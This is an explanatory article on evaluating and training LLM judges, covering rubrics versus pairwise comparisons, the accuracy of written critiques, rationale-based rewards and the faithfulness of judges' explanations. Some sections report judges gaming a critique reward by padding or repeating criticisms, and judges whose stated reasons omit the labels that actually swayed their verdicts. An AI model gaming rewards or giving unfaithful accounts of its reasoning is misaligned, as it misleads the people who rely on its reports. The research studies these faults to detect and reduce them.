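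The results may not apply to requests that have no official answer. Lin's judges gave almost identical scores to all six essays on each essay question, even with a detailed rubric. No human marked the essays, so nobody knows whether they were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

By contrast, in a study of German law exams reported in *SoK*, giving GPT-5 the grading scheme improved its agreement with human graders more than giving it the sample solution did, and giving it both helped most. But the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the graders.

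*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that the choice of judges mattered much more. It estimated how reliably a single judge could compare systems on four sets of questions. With nine judges, including an old one and a deliberately weak one, no set reached the conventional standard of reliability, however many questions it contained. With six current judges, three sets did. Adding questions averages out errors on individual answers, but it can't remove a judge's general preference for one system. Adding a second judge can therefore be more useful than adding questions.

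The rubric also has to suit the task. When the same study replaced a generic rubric for MT-Bench with the benchmark's own scoring method, the highest reliability a single judge could reach rose from 0.62 to 0.80.

### One request per criterion or one for the whole rubric?

A judge can score each criterion in a separate request or score the whole rubric at once. Separate requests reduced signs of a halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay audit, but it wasn't clear whether they also made the scores more accurate.

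Rao and Callison-Burch tested the accuracy of the two methods with three judges on nine sets of human-labelled responses. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the methods' accuracy was equivalent to within 5 percentage points. Seven comparisons were inconclusive, and four showed a significant difference. Judging the whole rubric at once was more accurate in two of those four, both on student essays, and less accurate in the other two.

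The two methods gave different verdicts on individual criteria in 12 to 24 percent of cases, depending on the judge, but repeating a whole-rubric request also changed 7 to 14 percent of verdicts. Because there was little consistent difference in accuracy, the choice may depend on cost. Whole-rubric requests cost about 45 percent less for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a smaller saving for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

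*Agreement Without Alignment* cites a somewhat different result from a study of essay scoring and instruction following, where separate requests tended to improve agreement with people and more complex rubrics reduced it.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found that judges make the same mistakes. They compared the LLM judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict but writes no text. On the sets with graded scales, they selected Jev's most confident errors. The LLM judges, which saw one criterion at a time, gave the same wrong verdict in 96 percent of these cases, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. Close agreement between judges, as in *Prosa*, is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

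### Rubrics against comparisons

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 51 lawyers to test rubrics against comparisons. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a set of realistic law-firm assignments from the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to revise a contract clause in a client's favour, and another is to prepare questions for a first interview with a defendant. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task.

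To have a standard that didn't depend on either method, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers. Each level applied to six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with the rubric or compared the three answers in pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

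| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Higher-level answer preferred | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A random order would have an average rank correlation of zero, so the rubrics recovered little of the intended order.

The first two rows differ so much because the rank correlation combines the judgments of many lawyers. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task. If each had a 67 percent chance of being right and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 93 percent of the time. With a 54 percent chance each, the majority would be right only about 64 percent of the time. The rank correlation shows what a large panel can achieve, while the percentage in the second row better indicates how reliable a single judgment is.

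In about three quarters of cases, answers from two different quality levels received the same points on a criterion. When an excellent and an intermediate answer received different points, the excellent answer scored higher only slightly more than half the time.

### LLM judges on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues gave the same tasks to eight LLM judges, and all eight preferred the higher-level answer more often when comparing answers than when using the rubric. The table shows results for five of them alongside the lawyers' results.

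| Judge | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Negative points explain much of GPT-5.4's poor result with rubrics. It gave excellent answers an average of 10.3 positive points and intermediate answers 9.4. But it deducted 3.0 points from the excellent answers and only 1.9 from the intermediate ones, so the excellent answers scored slightly lower overall (7.3 against 7.5). The excellent answers were longer, so the judge may have found more to penalise in them.

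When the researchers ignored GPT-5.4's deductions, its scores placed excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83 percent of tasks, up from 37 percent. Ignoring the lawyers' deductions made little difference.

### Did the comparisons measure quality or length?

The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3 percent of the lawyers' comparisons. The lawyers preferred the higher-level answer only 67 percent of the time, so they clearly didn't just choose the longer one, but length could still have influenced them.

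Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent answers stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new lower-level answers that were longer than the excellent ones. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

The researchers estimated the effect of length with a simple model. Let Q be the excellent answer's advantage from everything except length, and L the advantage from being longer:

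before: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

after: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, so Q = 0.070. By this estimate, length accounts for about 66 percent of the original advantage over chance, and the excellent answer would win 57 percent of comparisons between answers of equal length. That is slightly above the 54.2 percent for rubrics in the main experiment, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments.

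The model assumes that rewriting the weaker answer changed only its length. But a longer legal answer may also contain more useful analysis, so some of L could reflect real quality. The result still fits Tripathi and colleagues' finding that comparisons make judges more sensitive to features other than the one they should assess.

Length also makes the LLM judges' results harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the higher level more often than the lawyers did. This may be because it recognises good legal work, or because it was more sensitive than they were to length or other traces of the instructions that produced the answers.

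### Were the quality levels and rubrics a fair test?

Prompts, rather than lawyers' assessments of the finished answers, determined the quality levels. An experienced lawyer considered the variation realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 test comparisons. In some pairs, the supposedly weaker answer may have been better. The researchers chose this design because more obvious differences could have made the comparisons too easy.

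*SoK* objects that all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this with 1,500 pairs of answers that mixed different levels of the six qualities. GPT-5.4 preferred the answer with the higher average level in 58 percent of comparisons and 45 percent of rubric judgments. The advantage of comparisons persisted for one LLM judge, but no lawyers took part in this test.

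The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to this purpose. *SoK* notes that nobody had validated them against graded answers. In a sample of five rubrics, Yang and colleagues found that 80 percent of the criteria related to the six qualities, but most of those concerned completeness. An answer could mention everything on such a rubric and still contain shallow analysis. So the experiment shows that these rubrics worked badly for these differences in quality, but a rubric with more criteria on depth and judgment might have done better.

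### A different result on law exams

In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade 205 real student scripts from four US law-school exams. According to *SoK*, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. When GPT-5 had the rubric, neither comparing scripts in pairs nor scoring each part of the rubric separately did better than grading scripts individually.

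The details of the rubric mattered more than the details of the output. The most detailed rubric gave the highest agreement, but *SoK* treats this as a hypothesis because it is based on only four exams.

Cope and colleagues' law-exam study measured agreement with a professor's grades, which favours that professor's own rubric. *JudgmentBench*, by Yang and colleagues, instead measured whether judges could recover levels that the rubrics weren't written to distinguish. The law-exam study also let the judge use the rubric while comparing, so it tested whether comparison adds anything once the judge has good criteria.

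*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) found that giving criteria to a judge that compares answers can increase its agreement with people. For summaries, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.61 to 0.68 when the judge could consult a checklist. For content generation, it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 when the judge marked every criterion before giving an overall verdict.

### Ranking or diagnosis?

*JudgmentBench* and *Prosa* both provide evidence about ranking. For a developer who only needs to know which of several answers lawyers prefer, *JudgmentBench* supports comparisons, which are faster and may capture qualities that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. The developer should still control for length, and a preference alone won't show what to fix. *Prosa* shows that judges agree more on the order of systems when they use rubrics, but it doesn't show that the order is correct. The law-exam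 study supports using a good rubric to reproduce an examiner's grades.

Diagnosis requires correct verdicts on individual criteria, and a judge can get these wrong even when its overall score is accurate. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of how AI systems behave under pressure, Claude Opus 4.5 and human raters scored the same conversations from 1 to 5 and marked which good and bad behaviours they observed. Their scores agreed well, but the judge's F1 against the human majority was 0.69 on the good behaviours and only 0.11 on the bad ones.

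The raters may have interpreted some criteria differently, or the form they filled in may have caused part of the mismatch. Even so, a developer who chose what to fix from the judge's list of bad behaviours would often have worked on different problems from the ones people saw.

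## Do written critiques name the right flaws?

A written critique may give the wrong reasons even when its verdict is right, and having reasons at all can make it seem more trustworthy than a bare score. Researchers have four main ways to check the reasons.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the critique | how accurate and useful it seems | false claims that sound plausible |
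| Researchers plant errors in a text | how many known errors the critique names | false alarms |
| An editor revises the response using the critique | whether the response improves | which improvements came from the editor alone |
| Researchers compare the critique with human reasons | how many of those reasons it recovers | sound reasons that no human listed |

OpenAI did much of the early work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. People who read these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who didn't. In 2024 the company introduced CriticGPT, which criticised code. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. But it reported some bugs that didn't exist. People working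 with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

### How many planted errors do models find?

Recent tests have mostly used scientific papers. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors into papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs. The best model at the time identified the error in 39.1 percent of cases, even though it was allowed to name ten suspect passages per paper. Errors inserted by GPT-5 were harder to find than those inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

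Newer models find simple planted errors easily. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the models solved its first version immediately. The researchers had to delete key clauses as well as insert mistakes to make it harder. This fits Vishnubhotla and colleagues' observation that a judge was worse at noticing omissions. Different models also caught surprisingly different errors, so combining their critiques helps. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges using rubrics tended to make the same mistakes as each other.

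Planted errors may still be easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into papers, and human raters found that 34 percent of the 50 they checked didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. Every review system in the study did worse on real mistakes than on the planted contradictions.

These benchmarks also do little to measure false alarms. A model that names ten suspect passages in a *FLAWS* paper gets full credit if one of them is the planted error, even if the other nine are sound.

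### Matching a judge's reasons with human reasons

HelpSteer3's annotators wrote down why they preferred one response to another, which allows a different kind of check. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these comments to define "rationale consistency", the share of human reasons that a judge recovers.

The researchers first used GPT-5 to split the annotators' comments on each pair of responses into separate points, each a single specific complaint. GPT-5 also merged duplicates and dropped praise, vague remarks and contradictory statements. The researchers kept 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each, an average of 4.4.

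A judge then compares the two responses, lists its reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict. Every judge must list the same number of reasons, such as five, so none can raise its score by listing more.

Finally, another model compares the two lists. It gives each possible match a score sᵢⱼ, where i is the human reason and j the judge's reason. The score is 1 if the judge identifies the same problem with the same key evidence, and 0 if it misses the problem or mentions it only vaguely. Partial matches get 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" can't count three times. A program chooses the set of matches π with the highest total:

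S = max over π of Σ sᵢⱼ

The score for one pair of responses is S divided by the number of human reasons, and rationale consistency is the average score over all pairs. The metric measures recall, not precision.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, based on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". Response A gives four short ads with hashtags. Response B gives three labelled options under a heading that states a length of fewer than 100 characters. The annotators and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, preferred B.

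| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |
| Score | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading about the character limit. It didn't check whether A met the limit, although A's first ad is 119 characters long.

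The example also shows that the result depends on whether the human list is correct. The user didn't specify whether the limit of 100 was in characters or words. A's four ads contain about 65 words in total, so if the limit was in words, A complied and the third human reason is wrong.

### What does a score of 0.4 mean?

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower than o3's, although the two models chose the preferred response about equally often.

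The ranking of the models seems fairly robust. Scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of Qwen3 Plus (R² = 0.983). The researchers also built a second test set of 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators, and its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.85 with the original ranking.

The 0.4 figure is harder to interpret, because the natural comparison is what share of the listed reasons another person would find. Each list combines comments from up to three annotators, who often noticed different things. In one example, a user claimed that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and the final list had three complaints about the first response. Judging by the comments in the paper, one annotator had raised only one of the three and so would have scored 0.33.

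In the same case, GPT-5 gave a sound reason that earned no credit because it wasn't on the list. One annotator had noted that Hurd's first name was actually Douglas, but GPT-5 dropped the remark because it didn't criticise either response. When GPT-5 later acted as a judge, it complained that the first response had turned to another minister, Geoffrey Howe, without considering Douglas Hurd. The complaint was reasonable, since Hurd did serve in Thatcher's cabinet. It did no harm here because GPT-5 also found all three listed reasons, but when the number of reasons is limited, a sound unlisted reason can take the place of one that would have counted.

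*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 machine-written criticisms of scientific papers that matched nothing on a reference list. The researchers judged 40 percent of them correct but more specific than the reference, 27 percent plausibly valid, and only 13 percent clearly wrong, for example because they cited invented statistics. The researchers were assessing their own system, so they may have been generous, and a scientific paper offers more to criticise than a short answer does. Still, the result suggests that many unmatched reasons are sound. A rationale consistency of 0.4 means that a judge missed about 60 percent of the human reasons, but it doesn't measure how many of the judge's own reasons were false.

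### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) measured how often judges give a flawed critique when they choose the right response, by comparing their critiques with the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3. When the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed in 26 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge.

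In a typical example, the judge compared two responses about the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly preferred response A, but its critique described both responses as factually correct and A as better structured. According to the human critique, B was historically inaccurate because it blamed the Revolution mostly on Louis XVI's weakness. A developer who relied on the judge's critique would improve B's structure and leave the error in place.

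The researchers found hardly any such cases when models solved mathematics problems. They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A wrong method rarely produces the right number, but a judge that guesses between two responses will be right half the time.

We can estimate how many correct verdicts with flawed critiques could come from guessing. Suppose a judge either understands a pair and gives a sound critique, or guesses at random and gives a flawed one. On average, half the guesses will be right. If the judge's accuracy is a, wrong guesses and lucky guesses therefore each make up 1 − a of all verdicts, and the share of correct verdicts with a flawed critique is (1 − a) / a. The table applies this formula to the judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3.

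| Judge | Accuracy | Flawed critiques expected from guessing | Flawed critiques observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 24% | 34% |
| RM-R1 7B | 65% | 54% | 44% |

Guessing could therefore explain much, but not all, of the problem. Claude's critiques failed more often than guessing predicts, perhaps because the model used shortcuts that tend to pick the better response or gave sound reasons that the annotators hadn't mentioned. RM-R1's failed less often than predicted, which suggests that some of its wrong verdicts were systematic errors rather than random guesses.

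Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured the same fault and found a much lower rate of 12.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the same dataset, but Gemini 3 Pro summarised the annotators' comments into one reference judgment and then decided whether each critique captured that judgment's main reason. This may have favoured Google's models, and Gemini 3 Pro's own rate was only 5.6 percent. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had rates of about 12 percent when they reasoned before answering.

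Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the same verdict can have several valid reasons, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models from different companies mostly agree with the reference. Their results do suggest that many pairs have one obvious main reason. But a language model produced the reference, so the models could also agree with it because they all notice and overlook the same things.

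A judge's flawed reasons can matter even when only its verdicts are used. Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which chose the preferred HelpSteer3 response 74.7 and 74.1 percent of the time. RRM-32B's reasons were flawed in 59 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then used each judge's verdicts as the reward for training a smaller model. The smaller model kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, even as its reward rose.

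Across the judges in the study, the trained model's performance correlated 0.95 with how often the judge got both the verdict and the reason right, but only 0.37 with how often it got the verdict right. These correlations are imprecise because the study had only a few judges, several of them versions of the same model.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Most developers train judges with a reward that depends only on the verdict, and this can make the critiques worse. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with flawed reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent.

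Both Alibaba teams therefore added a reward for the rationale. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the two parts:

reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if wrong. The rationale score is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. For each reason that matches a human one, the program calculates what share of the judge's reasons, up to and including that one, match. It then adds these shares and divides the total by the number of human reasons.

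Suppose there are four human reasons, and the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match three of them. The rationale score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4, or about 0.69. If the same three reasons came third, fourth and fifth, the score would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or about 0.36.

Wang, Wang and colleagues instead give a bonus, λ, of at most 1 for a critique that matches the human one well enough.

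| Judge's output | Verdict-only reward | Multiplied reward | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, reasons match well | 1 | close to 1 | 1 + λ |
| Right verdict, no reasons match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With multiplication, a correct verdict gets no reward if none of its reasons match, while the bonus method still gives it a reward of 1. Both methods let the judge learn even when every judgment in a GRPO group reaches the right verdict, because the rationale scores can still separate good critiques from bad ones.

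### What the multiplied reward achieved

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two models with the multiplied reward and, for comparison, the verdict-only reward. They tested the resulting judges on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which includes subtle errors and misleading differences in style.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | verdict and rationale | 86.7% | 79.1% |
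| Qwen3-30B | verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | verdict and rationale | 87.1% | 82.0% |

These benchmarks check only verdicts, so the judges can't have improved just by imitating the annotators' wording. The researchers also trained another model with each version of the 30-billion-parameter judge. On a benchmark's creative-writing requests, that model scored 69 percent when trained with the rationale-trained judge and 62 percent when trained with the verdict-only one. On the benchmark's other difficult prompts, the difference was 2 points, within the margin of error.

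The rationales improved less reliably. On HelpSteer3, rationale consistency was 0.25 before training, 0.21 after verdict-only training and 0.37 after training with the multiplied reward. On creative writing, a new domain, the figures were 0.24, 0.17 and 0.25, so rewarding the rationale prevented a decline but barely improved on the original model.

The verdict also has to remain part of the reward. When the researchers rewarded only the rationale, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted it.

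### Stretching a limited supply of human critiques

Human critiques are expensive, and Wang, Wang and colleagues had them for only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, they trained a second model to predict whether a critique would have earned the bonus. They kept updating this model because the judge's critiques changed during training. Giving the bonus only where a human critique was available worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone on all the data.

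The 7-billion-parameter judge trained with this method did better on all seven test sets than the same judge trained without the critique reward. The paper gives the first judge's average accuracy as 64.8 percent, but the seven results listed average 63.4 percent. The judge trained without the critique reward averaged 61.6 percent, so the gain is about 2 points using the 63.4 percent figure.

The researchers also tested whether the critiques helped with revision. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise a small model's answers, making only changes that the critiques called for. On a programming test, the revised answers were correct 87.2 percent of the time with critiques from the new judge and 82.3 percent with critiques from the verdict-only judge. On mathematics problems, the figures were 68.4 and 67.0 percent. The same model made the revisions in both cases, so the differences probably reflect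 the critiques.

Judges can game a reward for critiques too. When the researchers rewarded recall, the judge wrote far too many criticisms to match more of the human ones. They switched to F1, which penalises unmatched criticisms, even sound ones that no annotator made. Later in training, the judge began repeating the same criticism, and its verdicts became less accurate even as its critique reward rose. The researchers then instructed the model that compared the judge's criticisms with the human ones to check for repetition.

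### Learning from one or two sentences

In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used annotators' reasons without turning them into a score. The same model serves as both student and teacher. The student gets a prompt and two responses and writes a judgment. The teacher gets the same material plus an annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of which response is better and why.

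At every token (a word or part of a word) in the student's judgment, both versions assign probabilities to what could come next. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If z is the annotator's explanation and sₜ is everything before token t, the loss is

loss = average over t of KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | sₜ, z) )

where π is the model and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A verdict-only reward gives the judge the same feedback for every token. Self-distillation can instead correct the specific point at which the judge chooses what to assess.

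For example, one student gave "originality" a probability of 0.83 as the next word when naming a criterion for a story. The annotator's explanation emphasised verifiable facts, so the teacher shifted probability towards words like "correctness" and "fidelity". In other cases, the explanation made the teacher almost certain of a single word. Hong and colleagues suspected that copying such certainty makes the student memorise particular phrases, so they ignored the 70 percent of tokens where the explanation most reduced the teacher's uncertainty.

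The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. "Focus" is a category of RewardBench 2 that tests whether a judge recognises high-quality, on-topic answers.

| Category | Verdict-only reward | Self-distillation, all tokens | Self-distillation, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
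| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Human explanations helped most where a judge has to decide which qualities matter. In mathematics, where it is already clear that the answer must be correct, the verdict-only reward worked better. Without selecting tokens, self-distillation did not improve results on average at this model size.

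Short human explanations also worked better than rubrics nearly eight times as long. When Hong and colleagues gave rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8 to a smaller teacher instead of the annotators' explanations, the student's average accuracy was 77.7 percent rather than 79.0 percent. They suggest that the explanations focused on the decisive reason, while the rubrics added less relevant criteria. But the comparison also changed who wrote the feedback, so it doesn't show that the rubric format caused the lower accuracy.

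Hong and colleagues removed ties, multilingual examples and duplicates from HelpSteer3's validation set, then found that 918 of the roughly 1,553 remaining examples were identical to examples in the training set. A judge trained and tested on the published version could therefore have seen many of the test examples, along with the human reasons, during training. This makes improvements on HelpSteer3 less convincing than improvements on separate benchmarks. The overlap may also partly explain why Wang, Liu and colleagues' training improved rationale consistency much more on HelpSteer3 than on creative writing.

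### Can a model check a critique without human reasons?

The simplest way to check a critique without human reasons is to ask another model whether it is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with the hand labels only 49 percent of the time when it assessed the critiques directly, but 86 percent when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73 and 92 percent. The sample is small, and the human critiques may have influenced the researchers' labels.

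Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, divided the task into smaller checks. Their method, DeCert, uses language models to score three properties of a rationale from 0 to 1:

- Soundness is whether the evidence supports each claim and the conclusions follow.
- Coverage is whether the rationale addresses the important differences between the responses.
- Decision support is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

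The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one property can't fully make up for a low score on another. Decision support is a demanding test. Suppose a rationale for preferring pasta response B establishes only that B is more correct. Correctness has a weight of 30 percent for general questions, so the other 70 percent could still favour A. In that worst case, the weighted comparison is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, which converts to a decision-support score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

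DeCert uses these scores to create training examples, including pairs of judgments that reach the same correct verdict, one with a better rationale than the other. The trained judges improved on HelpSteer3, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge reached the right verdict in both response orders 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 48.3 percent after verdict-only training. The rationales also agreed more with human ones, rising from 0.21 to 0.26 on a HelpSteer3 measure based on average precision, although training used no human rationales.

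Sun and colleagues also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fault, then checked whether the rationale changed accordingly. The rationales of a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B did so in 65 percent of cases before training and 89 percent after. The share of rationales that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34 to 11 percent. Calling a response "correct" without concrete evidence remained the most common fault, appearing in 25 percent of cases. The method inherits any errors of the models that do the checking, and Sun and colleagues tested it on only two 8-billion-parameter models.

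## Does a judge's explanation show why it decided as it did?

A judge's reasons can be true without having influenced its verdict. An explanation is correct if its claims about the responses are true, and faithful if it gives the considerations that determined the verdict. Suppose a judge compares two responses about pasta and prefers B, and the prompt says that an expert wrote B and an unknown author wrote A. The judge's stated reasons could all be true even if the label on B determined the verdict.

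| What determined the verdict | Explanation | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's error about boiling | "A has the physics backwards." | yes | yes |
| The expert label | "A has the physics backwards." | yes | no |
| A miscount of B's sentences | "B keeps to two sentences." | no | yes |

The first two rows contain the same explanation, so nobody could tell them apart by reading it. Rationale consistency can't distinguish them either, because it only measures how many human reasons a judge recovers.

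### Swapping the labels

To test faithfulness, researchers change one irrelevant cue, such as which response has an expert label, and check whether the verdict changes when the responses stay the same. If the judge prefers B when B has the label and A when A has it, the label determined at least one of the two verdicts. The researchers then check whether the judge's explanations mention the label.

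*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) did this with six kinds of invented labels. The labels described a response's source (expert, human, language model or unknown), its date (1950 or 2025), or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

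The table shows selected results. The shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first response when the labels were swapped. A positive number means the judge favoured the label named first.

| Labels | Texts | Judge | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | answers | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | answers | Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% |
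| 2025 or 1950 | answers | Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% |
| 2025 or 1950 | stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Human or language model | stories | Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| Educated or uneducated | stories | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3% |
| Educated or uneducated | stories | Qwen3 235B | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white | answers | Qwen3 235B | −3 | 46% |

The paper defines the shift as the share of verdicts that changed, but its tables give a net difference. If 20 of 100 verdicts moved towards the newer answer and 10 moved away from it, 30 verdicts changed but the net difference is 10 points. The labels may therefore have changed more verdicts than the tables show.

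Even a faithful judge wouldn't mention the label every time. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and changes its choice in 30 of them. Without labels, it would have chosen the same response both times, so the labels overturned only one of the two verdicts in each of those 30 pairs. A judge that mentioned the label whenever it overturned a verdict would do so in 30 of its 200 explanations, or 15 percent. GPT-4o had a shift of 30 points and never mentioned the date. For Qwen3's 74-point shift on stories, the same calculation gives a minimum of 37 percent, almost three times the actual rate.

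Gemma's explanations mentioned the date of factual answers often enough that they could have been faithful, but the paper doesn't report whether those mentions came in the pairs whose verdicts changed. Its explanations never mentioned the date of stories, although its verdicts on them shifted by 31 points.

Qwen3's explanations often mentioned ethnicity, but ethnicity labels had almost no net effect on its verdicts. The judge may have cited a factor that made no difference, or mentioned ethnicity only to dismiss it. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no explanation mentioned them.

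Some of these cues are partly relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, so there is some reason to prefer a newer one, though this preference is harder to defend for a story. Either way, a reader wouldn't learn from the judge's explanation that the date had affected the decision.

The judges also had to give their verdict before their reason. A language model writes its output in order, so the reason couldn't have influenced the verdict. The experiment therefore tests justifications written after the verdict by models that are now several generations old.

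### Labels on nearly identical summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) removed most of the difference in quality between the texts. In most of their experiments, the two summaries of a document were paraphrases by the same language model. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

Five small open judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared 1,000 pairs under several conditions. They saw no labels, labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software, the same labels swapped, or a "placebo" badge that sounded credible but carried no information. The researchers also tried three ways of judging:

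- In the direct format, the judge gave a verdict and then a brief explanation.
- In the criteria format, the prompt told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- In the evidence-first format, the judge collected quotations for each criterion and then scored the summaries using only those notes.

The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose summary 1, chose summary 2 or declared a tie.

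| Labels | Direct | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 / 460 / 0 | 97 / 63 / 840 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| Original | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Swapped | 800 / 200 / 0 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Placebo | 960 / 40 / 0 | 540 / 220 / 240 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts in the first two formats, but the experiment does not show that the judges favoured one source over the other. If a judge had favoured summaries attributed to a language model, swapping the labels should have reversed its preference, but all five judges still chose summary 1 most of the time.

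In another condition, the judges first saw the swapped labels and then learned the original ones. In the direct format, they changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts. Since they had mostly chosen summary 1 under both sets of labels, the correction itself may have prompted many of these changes.

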